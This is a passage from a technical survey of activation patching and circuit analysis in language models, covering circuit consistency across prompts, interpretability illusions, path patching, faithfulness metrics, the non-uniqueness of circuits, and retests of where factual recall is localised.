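Another approach uses a few exact patches to correct the remaining estimates. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) relies on most errors on a given prompt having the same sign. The method patches a small sample of components exactly, shifts all the unmeasured estimates by the sample's median error, and uses the rest of the budget to exactly patch the components with the largest estimates. With 256 exact patches per layer, this lowered the average error for the neurons of Gemma-2-9B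 by 17% to 26% compared with only checking the largest estimates for the same amount of time.

Both procedures already found nearly all of the ten neurons with the largest effects, so the correction changes the estimated effect sizes more than it changes which neurons rank highest.

Errors also tend to recur from prompt to prompt. For factual recall, Zhang and colleagues used each head's errors on earlier prompts to correct its average effect, which cut the error in those averages by 75% to 79% in two Qwen models. On IOI, the same correction raised the error by 52% in Qwen2.5-7B. They had measured the largest estimates on each earlier prompt first, and the errors in large estimates may not represent a head's typical error.

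### Do the same units recur across prompts and tasks?

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* compares circuits made of heads and MLP blocks with circuits made of neurons. It covers five models with up to 4 billion parameters, from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families, on six tasks: two-digit addition, Boolean logic, IOI, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and an easy and a hard set of science questions.

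They scored the units with two methods related to attribution patching. EAP-IG averages the gradient over five points between the corrupted and the clean input. RelP replaces the gradient with a modified signal that treats attention weights and normalisation as constants. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they took the highest-scoring 10% of units as that example's circuit. The task's circuit contained every unit that appeared in at least half of the example circuits.

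A circuit is consistent if the same units recur from one example to the next, measured as the share of an example's circuit that also belongs to the task's circuit. A circuit is specific if removing it hurts its own task more than removing another task's circuit does. The specificity gap is the drop in a task's accuracy when its own circuit is removed, minus the average drop when each of the five other tasks' circuits is removed.

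| | Components, EAP-IG | Components, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median reuse across examples | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Specificity gap, zero ablation | 0.7 points | 5.4 points | 29.4 points | 26.8 points |
| Specificity gap, mean ablation | 1.6 points | 6.9 points | 36.1 points | 30.7 points |

Component circuits are therefore consistent but hardly specific, and neuron circuits are the reverse. The replacement value makes little difference to this pattern.

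In the two Gemma models, part of the result under EAP-IG follows from MLP blocks being few and large. An example's circuit has 24 components, almost all of them MLP blocks. The model has only 26 MLP blocks, so two circuits with 24 MLP blocks each must share at least 22, whatever the tasks. An MLP block is also a much larger unit to patch than a head, so it is more likely to score highly.

This can't be the full explanation, because the gap is also close to zero in the Llama models (−0.6 and 0.2 points), whose circuits consist mostly of heads. Under RelP, by contrast, the gap is about 13 points in each Gemma model and near zero in the other three models, so the average of 5.4 points doesn't describe any of the five well.

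The researchers also removed only the components that belonged to one task's circuit and not to another's. Removing those from the addition circuit mostly affected addition, reducing accuracy by 95% on addition and 25% on the other tasks. For the remaining circuits, removal reduced accuracy on other tasks about as much as on the circuit's own task, or more. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components appeared in the circuits of all six tasks, and 14 of these were MLP blocks. Such a block may be "responsible for addition" in the sense that addition fails without it, but unrelated tasks also fail without it.

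The low consistency of neurons needs similar caution. If each example's circuit were a random 10% of the neurons, practically no neuron would appear in half of the examples, so even 3.9% is far above chance. The cutoff may also exaggerate the variation. When thousands of neurons have nearly equal scores, tiny changes in score decide which ones make the top 10%. Correlating the neurons' scores between examples would show how much of the variation comes from the cutoff.

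### Two scoring methods, two circuits

Changing the scoring method changed the component circuit more than changing the task did. For the same task and model, the component circuits from EAP-IG and RelP had an average overlap of only 0.23, where 1 means identical circuits and 0 means no shared units. Two EAP-IG circuits for different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56. Two circuits of 50 components would share about 19 components at an overlap of 0.23 and 36 at 0.56. For neurons, the overlap between methods was 0.16.

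Much of the difference involves MLP blocks, which EAP-IG favours in the Gemma models far more than RelP does. RelP also takes the gradient only on the corrupted run, as in a restoration, while EAP-IG averages it over points between the corrupted and clean runs. Some of the disagreement may therefore reflect the difference between restoring and ablating, and some may be approximation error.

Exact patching in both directions could separate these causes. For the 234 heads and MLP blocks of Gemma-2-2B, this would take only 468 patched runs per example. Until someone does this, a component's membership in one of these circuits is weak evidence that it matters. The contrast between components and neurons is better supported because it appears with both methods.

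### Learned features do not resolve the trade-off

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* uses EAP-IG in Gemma-2-2B to test whether features combine consistency with specificity. They might, because researchers train sparse autoencoders to separate what neurons mix together.

| Unit | Average reuse across examples | Specificity gap, as a share of baseline accuracy | Average size of a task's circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
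| Neurons | 9.4% | 29.7% | 2,242 |
| Features | 17.3% | 28.3% | 226 |

In the same model, reuse for component circuits was 91% to 100% on every task, and their specificity gap was −0.2%. Features are as specific as neurons and only slightly more consistent. Most of the gain in consistency comes from addition, where reuse rises from 4% with neurons to 41% with features. Dictionaries four times as large didn't increase consistency on the three tasks tested.

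The tenfold difference in size comes partly from the selection rule. The top 10% of neurons came from all 239,616, while the top 10% of features came only from those that differed between the clean and corrupted prompts, about 10,700 to 31,100 per example. An example's feature circuit was therefore already 8 to 22 times smaller than its neuron circuit before the researchers looked for units that recur. The similar damage from removing so few features is still notable.

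IOI shows how keeping only recurring units can mislead researchers. Removing the 256 features that recurred in at least half of the IOI examples left accuracy at 100%. Removing each example's own top 10% of features lowered the log probability of the right name by 12 to 20, which cut its probability by a factor of more than 100,000. The researchers conclude that the recurring features represent the sentence template, while the features that pick out the right name differ between sentences. Averaging over prompts would therefore attribute the behaviour to template features that don't produce it.

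### Components and neurons in CircuitKIT

Circuits found at two levels can reproduce a behaviour equally well but differ in how informative they are. *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) presents CircuitKIT, a software library that can search for circuits at either level, and tests it on the IOI task in Llama-3.2-1B. In the table, a score of 1 means the circuit fully preserves the behaviour, and 0 means it does no better than the corrupted run.

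| Units | Scoring method | Everything else set to corrupted values | Everything else set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Components | Single gradient | 0.958 | 0.215 |
| Components | EAP-IG | 1.000 | 0.346 |
| Neurons | Single gradient | 0.893 | −0.350 |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 1.000 | 0.241 |

With EAP-IG, switching from components to neurons hardly changes the result, and the search takes about as long. With a single gradient, the neuron circuit does worse, and when everything outside the circuit is set to zero, the model ranks the wrong name above the correct one. Seth and colleagues take this to suggest that averaging the gradient matters most for small units. In both EAP-IG rows, the replacement value affects the score far more than the choice of unit.

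This test is lenient because each circuit keeps 70% of the units, for example 371 of 528 components. The comparison also covers only one model, one task and one random seed. Its result is compatible with the low consistency of neuron circuits, since two circuits can contain different neurons and still preserve the same behaviour.

Seth and colleagues use "neuron" in a broader sense than usual. Of their 1,179,648 neurons, only 131,072 are MLP neurons. The others are the 2,048 numbers that each of the model's 512 heads writes to the residual stream. Comparing neuron-level results from two studies therefore requires checking what each study counts as a neuron.

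### How patching a direction can mislead

The finest option is to replace an activation's value along one direction and leave the rest alone. If v is a vector of length 1, the patched activation is

corrupted activation + [v · (clean activation − corrupted activation)] v.

Researchers usually train the direction v, adjusting it until the patch changes the output as much as possible. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) argued in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that the result can be an illusion. The trained direction may combine a "disconnected" part, which differs between the prompts but has no effect on the output, with a "dormant" part, which affects the output but does not normally change.

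Suppose a component's activation has two numbers, a and b. In the clean run a is 1, in the corrupted run it is −1, and b is always 0. A third number, s, bypasses the component and has the same value as a. The output measure is

Y = 3s + 6b,

which gives 3 in the clean run and −3 in the corrupted run. The component contributes nothing to this difference, because Y ignores a, and b doesn't change. Restoring the whole component puts (1, 0) in place of (−1, 0) and leaves Y at −3.

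Now patch only the direction v = (1, 1)/√2. The clean and corrupted activations differ by (2, 0), so v · (2, 0) = √2, and the patch adds √2 · v = (1, 1). The patched activation is (0, 1), and

Y = 3 × (−1) + 6 × 1 = 3.

Patching part of the component restores the behaviour completely, but patching all of it has no effect. The partial patch transfers the difference in a to b, which the network never uses for this task.

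Training the direction to maximize the patch's effect makes this problem worse. For a direction at an angle θ from the a-axis, the patch changes b by 2 cos θ sin θ = sin 2θ, so Y changes by 6 sin 2θ. The effect is zero along either axis and largest at 45 degrees, so training will lead to the direction used above.

In an MLP block of GPT-2 small, Makelov, Lange and Nanda found that patching one direction strongly affected the indirect object identification (IOI) task, even though patching the entire block did not. This can happen partly because each block has 3,072 neurons but writes to a residual stream with only 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its neuron activations have no effect on the block's output.

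### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argued in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that Makelov, Lange and Nanda defined an illusion too broadly. Even an intuitively correct explanation can meet this definition, so a test based on it may reject directions that the network uses. Wu and colleagues also attributed the illusions found in practice to how Makelov, Lange and Nanda trained and evaluated their directions.

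The same small network shows how a genuine direction can meet the definition. Treat all three numbers (a, b, s) as one activation. The direction (0, 0, 1) changes only s, which carries the signal. It can also be written as

(0, 0, 1) = ⅓ (1, −1, 2) + ⅓ (−1, 1, 1).

Moving along (1, −1, 2) changes Y by 6 × (−1) + 3 × 2 = 0, so this part is disconnected. Moving along (−1, 1, 1) changes Y, but this part is dormant because a and s are always equal in normal runs and cancel out, so the activation never varies in that direction. The two parts are at right angles, so the direction that really carries the signal fits the description of an illusion.

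Splitting a direction into parts is therefore not enough to tell whether it is genuine or misleading, but in this network, checking the values the output reads is. The misleading patch sets b to 1, which never happens in a normal run, whereas the genuine patch leaves b at 0 and sets s to 1, as in the clean run. Liu and Chen's test, which keeps later neurons within their normal range, uses a similar idea.

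Most of the suspicious patches that Liu and Chen found in unmodified models came from a search for directions, so a researcher who trains a direction should also patch the whole activation that contains it. If patching the direction has a large effect and patching the whole activation has almost none, patching the direction may be activating a dormant pathway, or the rest of the activation may be cancelling a real effect.

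## Patching components versus patching the connections between them

The patches described so far, whether of a whole layer or a single direction, change the input to every later component. The measured effect combines all the routes by which a component influences the output, and these routes can reinforce or cancel each other. Patching single connections lets a researcher test the routes separately.

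### The network as a graph

The input to a component j is the residual stream at that point:

input to j = initial vector + sum of the outputs of all earlier components i.

Each component is a node in a graph, and each term in this sum is an edge from i to j. The final output also reads the stream, so every component has an edge to the output. Pythia-410M has 408 components, counting attention heads and MLP blocks, but 80,581 edges.

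Patching node i replaces its term wherever it appears. Patching the edge from i to j replaces it only in the input to j:

patched input to j = input to j + (new output of i − old output of i).

All other components still read the old output of i. Component j then computes a new output, which can affect everything after it.

Edges join up into paths from input to output. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, use the example of a network with two layers, f₀ and f₁, which each add their output to the stream. If each path gets its own copy of the input x, the output is

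x₀ + f₀(x₁) + f₁(x₂ + f₀(x₃)).

In a normal run, the four copies are identical. Patching the node f₀ changes x₁ and x₃ together. To patch only the path through both layers, the researcher changes only x₃. Each layer doubles the number of paths, so in large models researchers usually patch edges or a few chosen paths.

### Path patching step by step

Heimersheim and Nanda motivate path patching with two mechanisms that make a simple test case. Suppose A is 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run, and B copies A. In the first mechanism, A acts on C only through B, so let C = B. In the second, A acts on C directly and B adjusts the signal, so let C = max(0, A + B − 1). C then responds only if B boosts A's signal above a threshold.

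To test the direct connection from A to C, a researcher can use the procedure that Wang and colleagues introduced for the IOI task:

1. Run the model on the clean and the corrupted prompt and save all activations.
2. Run it on the clean prompt with A's output set to its corrupted value, while holding B at its clean value. Save the input that C receives.
3. Run it on the clean prompt again, overwrite only C's input with the saved one, and let everything after C recompute.

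If C is the final output, the second step already gives the answer.

| What the researcher corrupts | C if A acts through B | C if A acts directly and B adjusts |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 1 |
| Node A | 0 | 0 |
| Node B | 0 | 0 |
| Edge from A to B | 0 | 0 |
| Edge from A to C | 1 | 0 |

Ablating the edge from A to B doesn't distinguish between the mechanisms any better than ablating the nodes does, so the researcher has to test the edge from A to C.

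Whether a connection counts as direct depends on which components the researcher treats as nodes. Wang and colleagues held the other attention heads fixed but let the MLP blocks recompute, so their "direct" effect of one head on another includes any influence that passes through MLP blocks.

*Interpretability in the Wild* built the indirect object identification (IOI) circuit backwards from the output. It first patched each head's path to the logits at the last token, which revealed the name movers and negative name movers. It then searched for heads that influence the name movers' queries, which help determine which tokens the name movers attend to, and found the four S-inhibition heads. Repeating this step on the S-inhibition heads led to the heads that detect the repeated name.

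This search found name mover 9.6 because patching its direct path to the logits greatly reduces the logit difference. In Vaidyanathan and colleagues' experiment, ablating the whole head increased the logit difference, because changes in later heads' outputs more than made up for the lost direct contribution.

### Direct and total effects

A component's direct effect comes only from its own term in the final sum, while its total effect, measured by patching the node, also includes everything that later components do differently in response. (Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues use "total effect" for something else, the effect of replacing the entire prompt.)

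Patching components and patching the connections between them can produce opposite rankings. *reward-lens* compares the two methods in Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, a reward model that gives an answer a single score for quality. The score is a weighted sum of the numbers in the final residual stream, so a block's direct effect is the same weighted sum of the block's own output. *reward-lens* measures total effects by replacing each block's output on a preferred answer with its output on a worse one. The table gives the top three blocks for one pair of answers that differ in helpfulness, with layers counted from 0 to 31.

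| Rank | By direct effect | By patching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | MLP block 31 (5.60) | MLP block 0 (30.31) |
| 2 | MLP block 30 (1.90) | MLP block 1 (11.53) |
| 3 | MLP block 29 (0.91) | Attention block 0 (6.09) |

The rank correlation between the two measures was −0.445 across all 64 blocks. The early blocks have little direct effect on the score, but every later block depends on them. Block 31 therefore appears most responsible when measuring which block produces the score directly, while block 0 appears most responsible when measuring what the score depends on.

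The patching evidence in this comparison is much weaker than the direct-effect evidence. The last MLP block was among the top ten by direct effect in 199 of 200 helpfulness pairs, but the patching results come from only one pair for each quality tested. On the correctness pair, attention blocks in the middle layers had the largest patching effects. A patching effect of 30.31 is also nearly five times the average score difference between a better and a worse answer (6.4). Because the two answers contain different words, the patch may give later layers information about one answer while they process the other, and this mismatch alone may change the score.

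*reward-lens* reports that patching the late MLP blocks had almost no effect, and suggests that parallel pathways compensate. Compensation can't explain the result for block 31, because no block comes after it. Its direct and total effects should be equal except for the final normalisation, which the direct scores leave out. The discrepancy for this block probably comes from how the study calculated the two effects.

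### What a list of components leaves out

Patching paths can also reveal gaps in an explanation that names the right heads. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues studied how a two-layer model without MLP blocks continues a repeated sequence. In the standard account, a previous-token head in the first layer adds information about the preceding token to each position, and an induction head in the second layer uses that information to find and copy the right continuation.

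They turned this account into a set of paths, fed unrelated text into all the other paths through the two induction heads, and measured how much the model's error on each token changed. On their scale, 100% means no change, and 0% means as much change as when every path through those heads receives unrelated text.

| Paths kept | Share explained |
|---|---|
| The standard account | 28.2% |
| Plus the same tokens read through other first-layer heads | 48.6% |
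| Plus a match on up to three recent tokens instead of one | 55.2% |
| Plus paths that let one induction head repeat earlier words regardless of context | 73.5% |

The first refinement already involves all eight first-layer heads. Later refinements raised the share explained by another 25 percentage points, but they would not have changed a list of the responsible heads.

### One circuit, many faithfulness scores

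Whether a circuit passes a faithfulness test depends on whether the researcher ablates nodes or edges. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, found that no two of seven earlier studies used the same method. They then retested the IOI circuit. Wang and colleagues had described it as a set of connections, but their faithfulness score of 87% came from ablating nodes, replacing their outputs with average values.

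| Change to the test | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Ablate edges instead of nodes | Much higher, with a median well over 100% when the test uses the circuit's token positions |
| Use activations from one corrupted prompt instead of averages | Lower, though the difference was statistically significant only for nodes |
| Ignore the circuit's token positions | Lower |
| Average over more corrupted prompts | Higher |
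| Use only sentences where the repeated name comes first | Higher than when the other name comes first |
| Average the percentages of single prompts | Much higher |

Ablating edges raises the score even though it removes more of the model. A node test leaves all connections between the circuit's heads intact, including those that Wang and colleagues did not list, while an edge test removes the unlisted ones too. If the score rises as a result, these connections must on balance have pushed the output away from the right answer. Miller and colleagues find the scores above 100% concerning because edge ablation with token positions is the test that best matches the circuit as Wang and colleagues described it.

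The last row of the table concerns the order of averaging and dividing. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 0.5 on another, and the circuit's is 3 and 1. Dividing the averages gives 2 / 2.25 = 89%, while averaging the two percentages, 75% and 200%, gives 137.5%. On real prompts, Miller and colleagues found outliers of tens of thousands of percent, so the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual sentences.

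They found similar sensitivity in two other published circuits. One names which of three sports an athlete plays. A model without any working circuit was right about a third of the time when averages replaced the ablated values, but it was always wrong when the replacements came from another athlete's prompt, because that prompt supplied a different sport.

Miller and colleagues conclude that "the ablation partly determines the task". Their clearest evidence is a tiny Tracr model, compiled from a program that calculates what share of the characters so far are "x". One edge carries only the positions of the characters, which are the same in every prompt. Replacing its value with one from another prompt therefore changes nothing, and the correct circuit for this kind of ablation doesn't need the edge. Setting the value to zero removes the position information, so the correct circuit for zero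 ablation does need it. Three automated search methods had appeared to make mistakes on this model because an earlier study compared circuits found with resampled values against the correct circuit for zero ablation. When Miller and colleagues used the correct circuit for the same ablation, all three methods recovered it perfectly.

The same question applies to the IOI circuit. A researcher who wants it to include whatever makes the model produce a name at all should replace ablated activations with zeros, because averages over similar sentences would still supply that information. Researchers have less freedom in choosing between nodes and edges. Miller and colleagues argue that anyone who describes a circuit as a set of edges should test it by ablating edges.

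### 75 circuits for one task

Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, tested whether different circuits imply different mechanisms. They used a copying task in which the model should continue a sequence such as A B C D … A B C with D. The rule never changed, but the tokens came from one of four frequency bands, from rare to very common, or from a mixture. For each of these five conditions, they drew three sets of sequences and ran an automated search called ACDC on five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which gave 75 circuits. ACDC goes through the edges and removes each one whose ablation barely changes the output.

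In the table, overlap is the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number of distinct edges in both.

| Model | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Transfer of band-specific edges | Accuracy kept by edges found in all five conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 0.80 | 0.76 | 81% | 71% |
| 160M | 0.59 | 0.56 | 93% | 67% |
| 410M | 0.45 | 0.43 | 96% | 53% |
| 1B | 0.48 | 0.47 | 94% | 45% |
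| 1.4B | 0.39 | 0.37 | 97% | 14% |

Two circuits for the same band differ almost as much as circuits for different bands. To test whether the differences between bands matter, Makou and colleagues added the edges found for only one band to the edges common to all five conditions. Edges specific to rare words should mainly help with rare words, but the gain in accuracy on the other conditions was 81% to 97% as large as the gain on the edges' own condition. Swapping internal states between bands also worked just as well as swapping them within a band.

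Whole circuits didn't always transfer so well. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits for the two rarer bands scored 92% on common words, but circuits for the two more common bands scored only 72% on rarer ones. Makou and colleagues attribute this asymmetry to size, since the circuits for rarer words contain more edges. When they repeated the experiment on subject-verb agreement, the asymmetry reversed in four of the five models. Band-specific edges again transferred well (94% to 99%).

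A test that never finds specialised circuits would give the same results, so they also ran a positive control. They trained small transformers on a task in which the first token of the prompt tells the model either to copy from the prompt or to answer from a memorised table. In six models, separate ablations confirmed that copying relied on attention heads and answering from the table relied on MLP blocks. In these models, the circuits for the two rules had an overlap of only 0.21, and edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. The method can therefore detect different mechanisms when they use different kinds of block. The control doesn't show whether the method would detect a subtler difference, such as two mechanisms that use the same edges at different token positions.

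### Keeping a component or only its selected edges

Makou and colleagues also compared two ways of testing a circuit. Edge-level evaluation keeps only the edges the search selected. Source-level evaluation, which they consider standard practice, keeps all outgoing edges of any component with at least one selected edge. The circuits in Pythia-1.4B contain about 2.8% of the model's 80,581 edges, or between five and six per component, while components have nearly 200 outgoing edges on average. If most components have at least one selected edge, a source-level test keeps most of the model's edges.

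They report that source-level evaluation inflates accuracy by 22 to 85 percentage points. The largest gap is in Pythia-1.4B, where accuracy rises from about 12% to 97%. These figures are for the edges common to all five conditions, not for complete circuits. Complete circuits in that model already reach 88% at edge level, so source-level evaluation could add at most 12 points. Source-level evaluation is therefore most misleading for incomplete circuits, where the additional edges make up for what is missing.

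For the IOI circuit, the stricter edge test gave a higher score, but here it gives a much lower one. The two results are compatible because removing unselected edges lowers performance if those edges help and raises it if they hurt. The logit-difference score can also exceed 100%, while accuracy can't. In general, then, a node-level score is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the edge-level score.

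### The argument that circuits are not unique

Makou and colleagues' results support a more general argument against speaking of "the" circuit for a behaviour:

1. Researchers accept a circuit as the explanation of a behaviour if it passes a certain test, such as reproducing the behaviour when they ablate everything else.
2. In a typical network, many different circuits pass that test.
3. These circuits are rivals, because they attribute the same behaviour to different parts of the network or to different algorithms.
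4. Neither the test nor a preference for simplicity selects one of them.
5. So passing the test doesn't establish that a circuit is the mechanism the network uses.

The strongest evidence for the second premise comes from networks small enough to check every possibility. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. They found 85 circuits that computed it perfectly by themselves. Each could be read as a combination of logic gates in 536 ways on average, giving about 45,500 explanations. They also started from two candidate algorithms and searched for places in the network that matched them under patching. Both algorithms matched perfectly, in 159 places altogether.

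As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit-based explanations rose from 38 to 910,000. The number fell when the network had to learn several logic gates at once, up to about four. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

These counts probably overstate the number of real alternatives. XOR has only four possible inputs, apart from the noise Méloux and colleagues added, so the test is easy to pass. Two circuits also count separately if they differ only by a single edge that does nothing. That matters more for the third premise than for the second.

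Language models provide fewer but more realistic cases. Wang and colleagues compared their 26-head circuit with a simpler one that leaves out the backup heads, the negative name movers and some others. The simpler circuit was more faithful, with a logit difference within 0.1 of the full model's, compared with 0.46 for the larger circuit. They still preferred the larger circuit because it behaved more like the model when they removed random heads or whole classes of heads from both the circuit and the model. But a search for the worst case found groups of heads whose removal made even the larger circuit differ from the model by 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference.

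The third premise is the most doubtful. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues describe a behaviour that depends on a majority vote among identical components. With five components, any three are enough to pass the test, so there are ten minimal circuits. These circuits are incomplete descriptions of the same vote rather than competing theories of the network, and a test that also required completeness would select all five components.

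### Replies to the argument

Méloux and colleagues consider the possibility that an explanation needn't be unique if it predicts what the network will do and lets people control it. This works only where the rival circuits give the same predictions. Two circuits can reproduce the same behaviour but give different predictions about what happens when someone deletes a particular head. Méloux and colleagues also suggest stricter tests that require a reason for leaving out each component, or using several different tests at once. They doubt that choosing the smallest circuit is enough, because one extra node is a poor reason to reject a different explanation.

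Makou and colleagues recommend repeating the search at least three times and keeping the edges that appear in most runs. On the copying task, the full circuits outperformed the edges found in all five conditions, but edges found in at least three conditions recovered at least 99% of that difference in every model above 70 million parameters. Of the edges found in all five conditions, 57% to 82% appeared in all three repeated runs, compared with 1% to 2% of the band-specific edges.

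Majority voting can fail when a model has many interchangeable routes. Suppose five routes are each sufficient, and each run of the search keeps one at random. Across three runs, there is a 4/5 × 3/5 = 48% chance that each run keeps a different route, in which case the vote discards them all. Something like this may explain why the edges common to all conditions retain 71% of the circuits' accuracy in the smallest model but only 14% in the largest. Researchers should therefore test the edges that survive a vote as a circuit of their own, as Makou and colleagues did.

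A more modest reply is to claim not a single circuit but an equivalence class, which is a set of circuits that all pass the same test. The claim then becomes "any of these sets of connections is enough for the model to copy the token under this ablation". Makou and colleagues think their search samples from such a class, but they are less sure why the class exists. The model may contain several independent routes, or the search may choose arbitrarily among connections that each matter little.

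Their own ablations suggest that the circuits are not fully independent routes. When they removed a circuit and kept the rest of the model, accuracy on the copying task fell to zero for 69 of the 75 circuits and to at most 0.44% for the others. An intact second route would have kept the model working. The circuits probably share some connections that the model can't do without and differ in others that can replace each other. It is reasonable to hold each shared connection individually responsible for the copying, but the evidence only supports holding the others responsible as a group.

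## Retesting the claim that facts are recalled in middle MLP layers

The best-known result of activation patching, Meng and colleagues' account of factual recall in GPT-2 XL, also attributes recall to a group of components. It combines four claims that could each be wrong independently: MLP blocks matter more than attention, the relevant blocks are in the early-to-middle layers, they act at the subject's last token, and their weights store the fact. Patching can directly test the first three claims, but storage needs a different test because patching changes only activations, not weights.

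### Replications in other models and on other prompts

Five studies repeated causal tracing with changes to the original experiment. Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, kept Meng and colleagues' settings but added prompts about grammar. Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, sorted prompts by how the model arrives at its answer. Fierro, Foroutan and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?*, tested three multilingual models. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, compared 17 models from four families. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, tested models that fill in masked tokens using the text on both sides.

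| Study | Models | Layers restored together | Early or middle MLP peak at the subject? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Niu and colleagues | GPT-2 XL | 10 of 48 | Yes for facts, but not for grammar |
| Saynova and colleagues | GPT-2 XL, Llama 2 | As in the original (10 in GPT-2 XL) | Clear only when the model recalls the fact |
| Fierro and colleagues | EuroLLM, XGLM, mT5 | 5 of 42, 4 of 32, 3 of 24 | In EuroLLM and mT5, but not in XGLM |
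| Choe and colleagues | GPT, Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek | Not stated | Yes in GPT and Llama; early attention stands out in Qwen |
| Park and Jo | LLaDA, Dream and two ordinary models | 10 of 32 or 28 | Yes, but weaker in LLaDA and Dream |

All five replications corrupted the prompt by adding Gaussian noise of three standard deviations to the subject's tokens. None replaced the subject with a different one. When Zhang and Nanda did so in GPT-2 XL, they found hardly any MLP peak. The replications therefore show how well the pattern holds for other models and prompts under noise, but not whether it depends on the noise.

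### Recalling and guessing

A model can complete "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden" because it has memorised the fact or because the name sounds Swedish. Saynova and colleagues looked through the 1,209 prompts that Meng and colleagues had used. They found 510 where the model probably relied on such a shortcut and 365 with subjects so obscure that it was unlikely to have memorised the fact.

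They then built four sets of prompts. For exact recall, they kept prompts about well-known subjects where the model's correct answer stayed the same across paraphrases and no surface cue could explain it. For shortcuts, they used invented names, which the model can't have memorised anything about. For guesses, they kept prompts where the answer was of the right type but changed with the wording. The fourth set was ordinary Wikipedia sentences that don't continue with a fact.

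In GPT-2 XL, only exact recall produced a clear peak in the middle MLP blocks at the subject's last token. For guesses and ordinary sentences, the late layers at the last token of the prompt mattered most. But a mixture of 330 recall, 340 shortcut and 330 guesswork prompts reproduced the classic plot, even though two thirds of the prompts don't show the pattern on their own. If restoring a window recovered 30% of the lost probability on recall prompts and nothing on the others, the average would be about 10%, with its peak at the same layers.

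This supports the original claim, but only for facts that the model really recalls. The evidence is narrower than it first appears, because GPT-2 XL's 1,322 recall prompts cover only 191 distinct facts. Saynova and colleagues also found that results within each set depended on the probability the model assigned to its answer, so the sets may partly separate high-probability answers from low-probability ones.

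The grammar results fit the same reading. Niu and colleagues found no separate early MLP site for agreement between determiner and noun, as in "this student". For agreement between subject and verb, MLP effects were strongest in layers 30 to 35, after the attention effects at around layer 25. They present this as evidence that the division of labour between MLP blocks and attention "is not stable", but a mechanism for recalling facts should be absent from grammar tasks that don't require recalling a fact.

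Niu and colleagues' results on facts are a better reason to doubt the claim. In Meng and colleagues' account, MLPs recall the fact, and attention in the late layers then copies it to the output. Niu and colleagues reproduced the early MLP peak but also found a weaker MLP effect in the late layers, and some individual facts showed strong MLP effects in both places. Fierro and colleagues found that late MLP blocks and late attention both mattered in all three multilingual models they studied.

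### MLP blocks or attention

The most direct challenge comes from Qwen models and the DeepSeek models distilled into them. Choe and colleagues tested each model on 100 facts that it completed correctly. They found that restoring early attention outputs at the subject's last token had notably large effects in the 1.5-billion-parameter versions of both, and took this as a sign that these models store facts in attention.

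A second experiment suggested the opposite. It restored the residual stream at the subject but held either the attention or the MLP outputs at their corrupted values in the layers where that kind of block had seemed most important. If the restored state works through those blocks, its effect should shrink.

| Model | Effect lost without attention | Effect lost without MLP |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 31% | 70% |
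| Llama-3.2-1B | 11% | 89% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 8% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 0% | 84% |

Choe and colleagues argue that this test understates attention's role, because information can take another route when one attention block is disabled. They therefore set the outputs of five adjacent layers to zero at the subject's last token. In the two Qwen-based models, blocking early attention this way substantially reduced how many of the model's top 50 tokens resembled words from Wikipedia passages about the subject. But this experiment can't show that the table is wrong, because it changed the outcome measure, the number of layers blocked at once, the replacement value and the starting run.

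Both results make sense if early attention supplies the input for later MLP blocks. Restoring the attention output gives those blocks clean information about the subject, which they can use to produce the answer. In the second experiment, the restored stream already contains that information, so removing attention has little effect. On this account, restoring attention is enough to restart recall in a noisy run, but recall still requires the MLP blocks.

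Choe and colleagues tested whether early attention mattered only because it combines the tokens of multi-token names, and found the same pattern with single-token subjects. Attention could still be supplying information about the subject in these cases, because a head can attend to the token at its own position. Its restored output can therefore contain a clean copy of the subject even when the name has only one token.

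The number of layers patched at once may also affect whether attention or MLP blocks appear more important. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, the attention effect was highly concentrated in one layer. Suppose restoring attention gains 5 points in one layer and nothing in the others, while restoring the MLP gains 1 point in each of ten layers, and the effects add up. Attention would then have the largest effect when layers are patched one at a time, but patching all ten MLP blocks together would gain 10 points, compared with at most 5 for attention.

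| Layers restored together | Largest attention effect | Largest MLP effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 10 | 5 | 10 |

A wide window favours whichever kind of block has its effect spread over more layers. Park and Jo restored ten layers at a time in Qwen2.5-7B and found a main site in the early MLP blocks and a secondary one in the early attention blocks. Choe and colleagues don't state their window width, so we can't tell whether it explains the different emphasis. The disagreement is also smaller than their headline suggests, since they describe the Qwen family as using both MLP and attention blocks.

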